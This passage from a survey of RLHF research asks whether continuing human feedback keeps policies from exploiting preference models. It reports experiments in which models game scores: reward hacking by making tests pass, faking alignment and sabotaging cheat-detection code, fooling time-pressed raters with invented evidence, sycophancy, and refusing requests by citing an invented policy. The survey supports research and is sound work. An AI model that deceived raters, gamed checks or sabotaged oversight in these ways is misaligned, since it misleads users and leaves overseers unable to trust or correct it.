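His evidence came from attacks on other neural networks. Training a network on the attacks that fool it usually makes it more robust, but new attacks still succeed. Gleave saw no reason why RLHF, which does something similar only as a side effect, should work better than this deliberate training. He also pointed out that skill doesn't guarantee robustness. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, lost 97% of its games to an attacking program trained with less than 14% as much computing.

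These comparisons are weaker than they look, because they measure resistance to a determined search for inputs that fool a model. The reader claimed only that the preference model would be accurate enough on the policy's own answers. Gleave replied that existing preference models fell short of even this, as the experiments with fixed preference models suggest. But those experiments don't show how many labels it would take to keep a preference model accurate on a policy's answers as the policy changes.

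A simulation by Ziegler and colleagues suggests how many human judgments a policy might need in an easy case. They replaced the raters with a program that always picked the most positive of four continuations, as measured by a classifier trained on product reviews. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. The policy wrote 2 million continuations in a run, so it needed only 1% to 3% as many judgments as continuations. The case was easy because the simulated rater never made a mistake, the training kept the policy close to its starting model, and positive sentiment is simple to learn.

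The reader thought that such efficiency was already good in practice and improved with larger models. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix these failures, which appear early and don't require a very clever policy. Gleave agreed that RLHF had worked well on the chat models of the time, but warned that people mostly hear about its successes. He suspected that it works with few labels because the starting model can already do the task, so the comparisons only have to pick out the right behaviour. Teaching a skill beyond anything in the human-written training text could take many more updates. Raters might not keep up, and developers would then rely on the preference model for longer between corrections. One reply was that such teaching might be unnecessary, because predicting human writing well enough might require a model to become more capable than the writers.

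Gleave also limited the argument to answers that people can judge. If an answer is too complex for raters to evaluate, no number of comparisons will correct the preference model's errors on it.

The reader suggested that developers could avoid the issue with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate preference model. DPO replaces each score in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$. By the formula for the best policy, this quantity differs from the score only by a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the term cancels when two answers are compared. Developers adjust the policy $\pi$ until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices.

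Gleave's hunch was that DPO hides the problem without removing it. The comparisons still constrain the policy only on the kinds of answers that people compared. The probability it gives to other answers is an extrapolation, as a preference model's score would be. However, DPO does remove the long search for high scores against a fixed network, during which the policies in the earlier experiments went wrong.

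### Rolling the policy back

In the ordinary loop, human feedback corrects the preference model only after the policy has learned the exploit, so further training has to undo it. Gleave proposed discarding the training that taught the exploit. Developers would train the policy against the current preference model for a stretch, have people compare its answers, and refit the model to those comparisons. They would then restore the last saved version of the policy and repeat the stretch with the refitted model. They could do this once per stretch, or until raters were satisfied, before saving the policy and moving on.

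*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a similar scheme. In the ordinary loop, the preference model has to score each new exploit correctly the first time the policy tries it, but with resets it only has to avoid being fooled by the same exploit again. Developers could also compare the policies trained before and after the refit. If they behave very differently, one has probably exploited its preference model.

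Gleave expected this to use many more labels than ordinary training. If a run has ten stretches and each takes three attempts, raters judge 30 batches of answers instead of 10, and the computing also triples. He suggested that the extra labeling and computing would be a useful measure of how serious the fragility of preference models is. With a robust model, nearly every first attempt would pass, so little extra would be needed.

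The scheme aims to produce a policy that training has never rewarded for bad behaviour, but it can do this only for behaviour that raters notice. A check of 2,000 answers would usually miss an exploit that appears in 0.01% of answers, and the saved policy would keep whatever it had learned from that exploit. The value of rolling back also depends on whether exploits do lasting harm to a policy even when raters correct them, which is disputed.

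### Fresh labels compared with old ones

Ziegler and colleagues directly tested the value of continuing feedback on two summarisation tasks, one using news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and the other using Reddit posts. For each task, they trained one policy with 60,000 labels collected during the run and another with 60,000 labels on the starting model's answers only. They measured quality with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, and also asked people which summary they preferred.

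| Task | ROUGE, fresh labels | ROUGE, old labels | Raters preferred fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 28.7 | 25.6 | 65% |
| Reddit posts | 11.2 | 11.1 | 64% |

Fresh labels raised ROUGE by 3 points on the news articles and by almost nothing on the Reddit posts. Each human comparison covered 1,024 texts, with three raters per text, so chance in the choice of texts can't explain results near 65%. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, but its table of results gives 64%.) The paper also notes that the policy trained on old labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

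Differences between training runs are a bigger worry, because human labels were too expensive to repeat the runs. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the 3-point gain may be "largely noise", and their other results support the warning. On the news articles, policies trained with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 fresh labels got ROUGE scores of 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7. These runs differed only in the number of labels, yet their scores were up to 2.6 points apart, and the run with the fewest labels did best. On the Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy with 30,000 fresh labels to the one with 60,000 in 60% of cases, nearly as large a margin as fresh labels had over old ones.

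Fresh labels made no clear difference in the two writing-style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the policies trained with and without fresh labels tied at 50% for cheerful text, and the one with fresh labels won 52% to 48% for vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need very little data. The KL penalty also kept these policies close to the starting model, which limited how far their text could move from the kind that raters had already judged.

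This roughly fits the argument that fresh labels matter more once the policy's writing no longer resembles the samples people labeled earlier. The Pong agents that learned to rally without scoring are a more striking example. But for written answers, the direct evidence here comes from single runs on small models. The people who judged the summaries also came from the same pool as the raters whose labels trained the preference model, so their judgments would not reveal a mistake that those raters made consistently.

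### How much fresh feedback developers collect

The benefits depend on developers collecting the comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic report that they updated their preference models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, and that this improved both the data and the models. InstructGPT, from the same year, was closer to the offline arrangement.

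In the 2023 exchange with Gleave, the reader assumed that developers collect feedback during training to prevent exploitation. Gleave agreed, but said that they seem to collect as little as they can because collecting it is so much trouble. The difficulties Ziegler and colleagues had with their own system make this believable.

Another language model can make the comparisons more cheaply. It can judge thousands of answers between updates, which largely solves the speed problem and makes rare exploits easier to find. However, the argument then holds only if that model marks the exploits down, and it may share the preference model's errors. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 preferred answers that refused the request by citing an invented policy, so fresh comparisons from such a judge would have confirmed the exploit's high score.

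## Whether retraining corrects the preference model in time

Fresh feedback can fail because what the preference model learns from one round of comparisons doesn't carry over to the policy's next exploits, or because the correction comes after training has already damaged the policy. Ziegler and colleagues' single runs were too few to settle either point. Later researchers repeated the whole loop many times, with a gold model in place of people.

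### Four rounds with a simulated rater

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of feedback on a small policy, a 410-million-parameter version of the open language model Pythia. The preference models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion.

In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers fitted a new preference model to these choices and trained a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to only 0.0001, so the penalty did little to restrain the policy. Every 300 steps, they measured the policy's average gold score on 2,000 other instructions. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds, and one with four.

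In the first round, the policy overoptimised so badly that its average gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the starting model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The gap between the preference model's score and the gold score shrank from round to round but never closed, and most versions gained little after the third round.

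The researchers also compared several ways of running the loop.

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the preference model | All rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; latest round only | All rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Score used to train the policy | Latest model; average or lowest score of all rounds' models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters; average and lowest score gained most from 160 million |
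| Where the policy begins each round | Starting model; last round's policy; a point between the two | Starting model was safest; last round's policy did worst |

Pooling all rounds also gives the preference model more data, 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation. But later policies also did better than the first round's when the preference model learned from only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so it matters which model's answers the rater compares. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers would have better separated the effect of more data from the effect of newer answers. The first round was also easy to beat because it had only 1,000 comparisons, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, preference models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

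Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. At high divergence the distributions again grew apart in every round, fastest in the first. This comparison can also miss errors because it measures how often each score occurs, not which answers receive it, so it would not detect a preference model that swapped the scores of the best and worst answers.

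### Starting again or carrying on

Whether policies recovered depended on where they started each round. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that were reset to the starting model improved every round, using the same method to sample comparisons.

In the compromise version, the researchers started policies from the average of the previous round's initial and final policy weights. These policies improved steadily, and did even better with the larger preference model. But averaging did not correct runs that had gone badly wrong either.

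Restarting the policy resembles Gleave's proposal to roll it back after each correction, except that restarting discards all of the policy's earlier training, not just the latest stretch. The old policy is still useful because its answers show the rater what the exploits look like. The next policy then starts without those exploits and trains with a preference model that has learned to score them lower.

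The preference model was corrected slowly. The published settings suggest that the policy wrote about 48,000 answers between refits, if each step used a batch of 32 and each answer was used four times. Ziegler and colleagues' policies wrote about 105,000 on average. In the first round, the interval was long enough for quality to collapse. Refitting therefore came too late to protect the policy being trained, but in time for the next one.

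Restarting requires a full training run every round, and no policy can build on what an earlier one learned. Wolf and colleagues think weight averaging might overtake restarting after more rounds.

The experiments also avoided some of the difficulties of human feedback. The rater was a gold model, whose judgments did not vary with fatigue or shift over time. It judged both the training data and the final answers, so any flaw in its preferences counted as quality. Answers had at most 256 tokens. The policy was tiny by current standards, and a more capable one might find exploits that a small preference model cannot learn to recognise. But it might also need fewer corrections, as Gleave's interlocutor expects. Four rounds with a 410-million-parameter model are not enough to show which will happen.

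### Why the loop need not settle

Ideally, repeated refitting would end with a preference model that no longer needs correcting. Wolf and colleagues describe such a model with a concept from the study of predictions that change what they predict. Let $\phi$ be the preference model's weights, $D(\phi)$ the distribution of answers from a policy trained against it, and $\ell$ the loss on those answers. A model with weights $\phi_S$ is stable if

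$$\phi_S = \arg\min_\phi \; E_{(x,y) \sim D(\phi_S)}\left[\ell(x,y;\phi)\right]$$

In words, developers train a policy against the model, collect judgments of that policy's answers, refit, and get the same model back.

A theorem guarantees that repeated refitting approaches such a point at a steady rate, provided that the loss is well behaved and a small change in $\phi$ causes only a small change in the answers. PPO generally violates the second condition. In the formula for the best policy with $\beta = 0.0001$, raising an answer's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A tiny correction to the preference model can therefore lead the policy to produce quite different answers, on which the preference model has other errors. The improvement over four rounds is an experimental finding without a theoretical guarantee.

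### A policy that ignores the next refit

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give a reason to expect trouble even when refits are frequent. They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with weights $\theta$, is the leader, and the preference model, with weights $\phi$, is the follower because developers refit it to judgments of the policy's answers.

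Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's training objective, which is its average score minus the KL penalty, and let $L(\theta,\phi)$ be the preference model's loss on the policy's answers. A policy that took the next refit into account would maximise

$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

By the chain rule, the slope of this objective has two parts:

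$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

PPO follows only the first part, which treats the preference model as fixed. The second part, the steering term, measures how a change in the policy's answers would change the refitted model and hence the scores. Gauthier and colleagues show that including it amounts to ordinary training on a modified score:

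$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g, I(x,y) \rangle$$

Here $\bar g$ is the direction of change in the preference model's weights that would raise the policy's average score fastest, and $I(x,y)$ is the direction the weights would move if the answer $y$ counted slightly more in the refit.

This looks like an invitation to manipulate the preference model, but a simple case shows why foresight can help. Suppose that raters report each answer's true quality $U$ as a number, and that developers fit the model by least squares, with a constant term that can take any value. Then the fitted scores must average to the true quality of the policy's answers, since otherwise changing the constant would reduce the error. The policy's average score after the refit equals its average quality, so

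$$F(\theta) = E_{\pi_\theta}[U] - \text{KL penalty}$$

A policy that fully accounts for the preference model's retraining gains nothing from answers that are overrated today, because retraining is expected to remove the undeserved points. When the feedback consists of comparisons instead of ratings, the gain isn't guaranteed to be exactly zero.

Ordinary training lacks this foresight, and a small example shows what can go wrong. It uses the constants of an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, reduced to one dimension. Let an answer be a number $y$ whose true quality is

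$$U(y) = 10\,e^{-0.3(y-3.46)^2}$$

so the best answer is 3.46. The preference model can only give scores of the form $wy$, and the policy pays a cost of $0.1y^2$, which plays the part of the KL penalty.

Suppose the policy has found the best answer. Refitting the preference model to that answer's quality of 10 gives $w = 10/3.46$, or about 2.89, so the model scores the answer correctly. But it also adds 2.89 points for every further unit of $y$, while the cost rises by only 0.69 per unit. The policy therefore increases $y$ and stops only at about 4.99, where the true quality is about 5, half of its peak. The preference model scores this answer correctly too, so another refit changes nothing.

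In this example, the preference model is accurate about what the current policy writes, which is the only accuracy required in the argument for fresh feedback. The policy still gets worse because training follows the changes that the model scores as improvements. The example is extreme because the policy writes only one answer. If it also wrote answers slightly above and below 4.99 and raters compared them, the raters would prefer the lower ones, $w$ would turn negative, and the policy would move back.

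The way developers pair answers therefore affects what they can learn from comparisons. In their theory of comparisons, Gauthier and colleagues pair each answer from the policy with one from a fixed reference policy. These pairs show how much the policy has improved or declined overall. Pairs in which both answers come from the current policy are more useful for deciding what to change next, but they cannot reveal a flaw that all the policy's answers share.

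In the full version of the experiment, each answer had 50 dimensions, only three of which affected true quality. Under ordinary training, the policy moved further and further along the other 47, and quality dropped.

Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse and describe it in two ways. In the first, feedback on the exploits reinforces the preference model's errors. In the second, refitting corrects each error, but by then the policy is exploiting another. The one-dimensional example matches neither, since feedback there leaves the error in place without strengthening it. Of these three cases, fresh feedback would be harmful only in the first.

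### Restoring the missing term

The remedy they propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to the score. The exact term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row for every weight in the preference model, which is impractical for a large network. With numerical ratings and a squared-error loss, their approximation is

$$-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y) \rVert^2$$

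where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them. The last factor is large when a refit on this answer would change its score a lot. Suppose an answer of quality 6 has a score of 9 and the last factor is 100. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the answer loses 1.5 points.

This version needs the true quality of every answer, and developers who knew that would not need a preference model. A second version, called lookahead, uses the latest refit to estimate the error. If the refit lowered an answer's score, lookahead lowers it further, on the assumption that the answer is still overrated.

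Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model from Meta. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. A frozen copy of the same language model stood in for the human rater. The trained policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

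| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the rater's preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the rater's preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first version did clearly better than ordinary training, but it had the advantage of consulting the simulated rater about every candidate answer. Developers could use only the lookahead version, and its result is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run.

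The simulated rater also used an odd measure of quality, preferring whichever answer was more predictable to it, token by token. Since the policy had started from the same language model, consulting this rater pulled it back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The judge had instructions to penalise confident falsehoods, which may have favoured cautious answers. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the policy from ordinary training answered about 2%, while the one trained with the first version of FPO declined to answer.

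The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it cannot show whether ordinary training made the answers worse. The evidence for collapse therefore comes from the artificial experiments, where a known formula defines true quality.

### When refitting fails and when it works

In those experiments, collapse depended mostly on how well the preference model could represent true quality. In one experiment, Gauthier and colleagues used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the preference model and kept refitting it on the latest 50 examples. Over 4,000 rounds of ordinary training, the policy first improved and then drifted away from the best answer. When they widened the layers to 256 units, the collapse largely disappeared.

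The amount of past data kept for retraining also mattered. With the small network, keeping the last 500 examples instead of 50 did not reliably help. Keeping every example let ordinary training come close to the best answer. A preference model that is no longer trained on old data can go back to overrating an answer whose score earlier training had lowered.

The theory also assumes that developers refit the preference model almost fully between policy updates, and that the model's loss has a single minimum with upward curvature in every direction. Real neural networks do not meet the second assumption. Gauthier and colleagues checked the small network at 81 points in training and found downward curvature in some direction at every one. Their approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the more exact one at most of these points.

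On this reading, the two studies largely agree. The best version of the loop in Wolf and colleagues' experiments kept all past comparisons, which also helped prevent collapse in the other study. It drew both answers in each pair from the latest policy and began each round with a fresh policy, so drift could not build up across rounds. The version that failed kept training the same policy on a fixed-size sample of the data, which is closer to the set-up that collapsed in the other study.

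The gold model was between 44 and 100 times as large as the preference models, which probably could not reproduce all of its judgments. Overoptimisation still shrank, so a preference model need not represent quality perfectly for repeated retraining to help. The gap that remained after four rounds might reflect what the smaller preference models could not represent, since the larger ones did better.

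For a large preference model, the limit would appear where judging an answer takes more skill than the model has. Suppose raters can check a proof but the preference model can only detect a confident tone. Raters will approve confident proofs that are right and mark down those that are wrong. Refitting on these labels, however many there are, can change how much the model values confidence but can't teach it to tell the two kinds of proof apart.

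### Searching for exploits before the policy finds them

Developers can look for exploits before the policy discovers them. A training method called Adv-RM starts with the attack by Bukharin and colleagues, which searches for answers that one preference model scores highly and another scores very low. Developers then train the preference model to give those answers low scores.

The researchers keep an attacker's answer only if it scores above the average for the starting model's answers and the two preference models disagree about it unusually strongly. They then pair it with an above-average answer from the starting model and label the attacker's answer as worse, without having a person read the pair. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, train a new preference model from scratch, and attack the new model. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

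In training on real preference data, the method kept policies better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as an ordinary preference model did. The runs were short, since ordinary training reached its best policy after about 80 steps. In a separate experiment with a gold model, the method improved the best policy only slightly, but quality fell much less afterwards. So the method gives developers more time before they must stop or collect new labels, but not a much better policy if they already stop at the right moment.

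Adv-RM took 672 A100 processor-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on the price of the human comparisons it saves, which Bukharin and colleagues did not measure. They used language models and another preference model to judge the results on real data, but the same study found that such judges can miss attacks that people notice.

Disagreement between preference models is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on the starting model's ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. This helps explain why Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement to find training examples but don't subtract it from the score during ordinary training, where it would add mostly noise.

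The automatic labels can also be wrong. When people judged the attacks on the largest model, they rejected the high-scoring answer in only 79% of pairs. If the pairs added to training were no better, about one in five would give the preference model wrong information or no useful information. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacker keeps finding similar answers. Exploits found against one preference model seldom worked on another, so developers would need to search again for each model.

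Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a cheaper search called REFORM, which needs no reinforcement learning for the attack. To find bad answers with high scores, they first train a language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write the kind of answer people reject. As it writes, the preference model steers it. Among the most likely next tokens, the method picks the token $v$ that maximises

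$$r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $\pi^-$ is the model trained on reversed preferences, and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The first term looks for a high score. The second, together with the short list of likely tokens, keeps the text readable and of the rejected kind. A mirrored search finds good answers with low scores.

Pathmanathan and Huang ran these searches on the 5% of training pairs that the preference model found easiest, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence it most. The corrected examples added about 10% to the training data. The new preference models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelt words, but not to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within the noise of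 a test with 512 pairs.

A policy exploits a preference model by finding bad answers that get high scores. REFORM was only about as good at finding these as simpler methods such as random changes. Its clear advantage was in finding good answers with low scores. Policies trained on the corrected model gave less harmful answers, but Pathmanathan and Huang used early stopping in their PPO runs and do not report how much longer training could have continued.

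Both methods help where human sampling is weak, since a search can find an exploit that appears in one answer in 100,000 long before raters would see it. But they cannot replace raters, because Adv-RM misses errors that its preference models share, and REFORM relies on the reversed model to identify what people dislike. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label what the search finds. Developers only need to remove exploits that the policy could reach through ordinary training. REFORM's fluency term favours answers that the policy could reach this way. Adv-RM rewards its attacker for answers unlike ordinary ones, so the policy may never have reached some of the exploits the attacker finds, such as long text with gibberish in the middle.

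### Whether a correction undoes what the policy learned

Correcting the preference model does not immediately correct the policy, because earlier training has already changed the policy's weights. Further training has to change them again, and it does not always succeed. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents with continuing feedback occasionally exploited the preference model, but their play recovered. Wolf and colleagues continued training the same language policies from one round to the next, and those policies did not recover.

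The likely reason is the loss of variety observed in these policies. If a policy uses an exploit in 99.9% of its answers, a collection of 256 answers will usually contain no good one for the corrected preference model to score higher. The KL penalty in these runs did not help return the policy to the starting model either, because it measured divergence from the policy at the beginning of the current round.

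Gleave describes a more serious harm. He pictures training as a path through the space of possible programs, some capable and aligned with people's interests, some capable and harmful, and many useless. If a harmless model gets rewards only for good behaviour, he finds it plausible that it can become more capable and stay aligned. But if the preference model rewards bad behaviour at some point, training may build up a part of the network that works against the developers. When they later penalise the behaviour, training might remove that part or make it better at fooling the training process. Gleave says he does not know which would happen.

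The other person in the discussion did not see why errors in the preference model would be dangerous. He argued that a policy exploiting them would give worse answers, and that developers would notice and fix the problem for commercial reasons. He worried instead about answers that fool the human raters, because nobody would notice those.

The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit in a way that the tests counted as success. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users, and in 12% of trials sabotaged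 code meant to detect cheating.

Correcting this only partly worked. Training with human-feedback methods on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it kept misbehaving as an agent on longer tasks. More varied safety training worked better. These results support Gleave's worry that a rewarded error can have effects beyond the error itself, and that a correction may work only in the situations where developers apply it.

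Exploiting a preference model may not have the same effect. The rewards in that study came from automatic tests on code, where tricking the test is plainly cheating, and the researchers had told the model about the tricks beforehand. Padding an answer or adding a list isn't obviously cheating. This difference seems to matter, because when the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

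The harm therefore seems to depend on what the policy learns about itself from exploiting the preference model, which varies between exploits. A policy that learns to write longer answers has probably learned little else. One that learns to invent a usage policy in order to refuse a request, as in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, is being rewarded for deceit, so the interlocutor's confidence is harder to share in that case. Wolf and colleagues measured only the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, so their results would not have shown a lasting tendency to deceive in other settings.

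## Whether human raters can recognise the exploits

For fresh feedback to help, raters must also mark exploits down. They will reject gibberish, but they may miss a readable exploit if they read too quickly, and by definition they prefer answers that fool them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three ways to score an answer. $R^*$ is what developers really want, such as whether a program is correct. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating a person gives in limited time, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score that training uses, usually a preference model's. The error in the training score then has two parts:

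$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = \left(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}\right) + \left(R^{\text{human}} - R^*\right)$$

Refitting the preference model can shrink only the gap between its scores and the raters' judgments.

### Errors that new comparisons leave in place

Suppose the starting model's answers are 80% correct, 10% visibly bad and 10% subtly wrong. Raters choose a correct answer over a visibly bad one 95% of the time. But they choose a subtly wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident. A preference model that predicts these choices perfectly scores the visibly bad answers 2.94 points below the correct ones and the subtly wrong answers 0.20 points above them. The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty then gives these shares:

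| | Correct | Visibly bad | Subtly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 84% | 0.03% | 16% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 52% | almost none | 48% |
| Best policy, β = 0.05 | 13% | almost none | 87% |

Mild optimisation makes the policy more accurate because it removes the errors raters notice. Further optimisation can raise the preference model's score only through errors they miss, and accuracy collapses. Another round of human comparisons would not help, since raters would still choose the subtly wrong answers 55% of the time.

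Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result about sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. For a prompt $x$, take every pair of an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$, weighted by how often the starting model writes them, and average the log-odds that raters choose agreement:

$$B(x) = E\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right]$$

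If the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the raters' choices exactly, a well-fitted preference model gives agreement a higher average score if and only if $B(x)$ is positive. When $B(x)$ is positive, a small amount of optimisation makes agreement more common.

Mild optimisation can make agreement rarer even when raters favour it in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They favour agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so mild optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger optimisation can reverse this, because its effect depends more on the few highest-scoring answers.

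### Judging answers against the clock

Wen and colleagues tested whether training against imperfect scores produces answers that fool people. In one task, a policy answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, on Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which option was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

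Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the questions, they used two preference models, one fitted to earlier human judgments of such arguments and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a preference model, so they scored each program by whether it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the participants, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

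People judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training. The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong.

| Training score | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised preference model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
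| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. With the specialised preference model, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly more time on the programs than before, so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the case.

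The trained policies invented more convincing evidence. One supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The policies also contradicted themselves less often in their arguments. Their programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

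When Wen and colleagues instead trained policies on whether answers were actually correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that training on flawed scores had made wrong answers more misleading.

### The dispute over the experiment

The scores were more flawed than the paper reported. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the paper's training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The preference models saw none of the passage, so they couldn't check the policy's answers against it. When the policy couldn't find the right answer, almost the only way it could raise its score was to write more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original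 training, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training for the general preference model with the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose.

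*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the preference model imitates people who lack the time to check long sources. A commenter objected that Wen and colleagues' paper had presented its set-up as ordinary practice, and that other researchers had cited it that way.

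The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches policies to mislead people. If a policy can get approval by answering correctly, training may well make it more accurate. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many of the improved policy's wrong answers people would accept. They also found less severe cuts in about a third of the programming problems, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect in that task.

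The measurements of the raters are still valid. Unlike the preference model, the raters could read the passage, and they still accepted most of the trained policies' wrong answers. The same situation could also arise without a bug, whenever developers train a policy on problems it cannot solve and raters cannot check.

### Agreement with users' mistakes

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. It got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a large preference model trained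 on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer would be chosen. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of choosing an answer by more than about 6 percentage points with the others held equal. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers, who could not look anything up, chose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. The persuasive answers were unusually strong because a preference model had picked each from 4,096 samples. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The preference model for Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the false answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

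The same preference model chose more truthful answers when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthfulness. Without that request, the model evidently did not use everything it could detect about truth when scoring answers, so raters' ignorance can't explain all of its mistakes.

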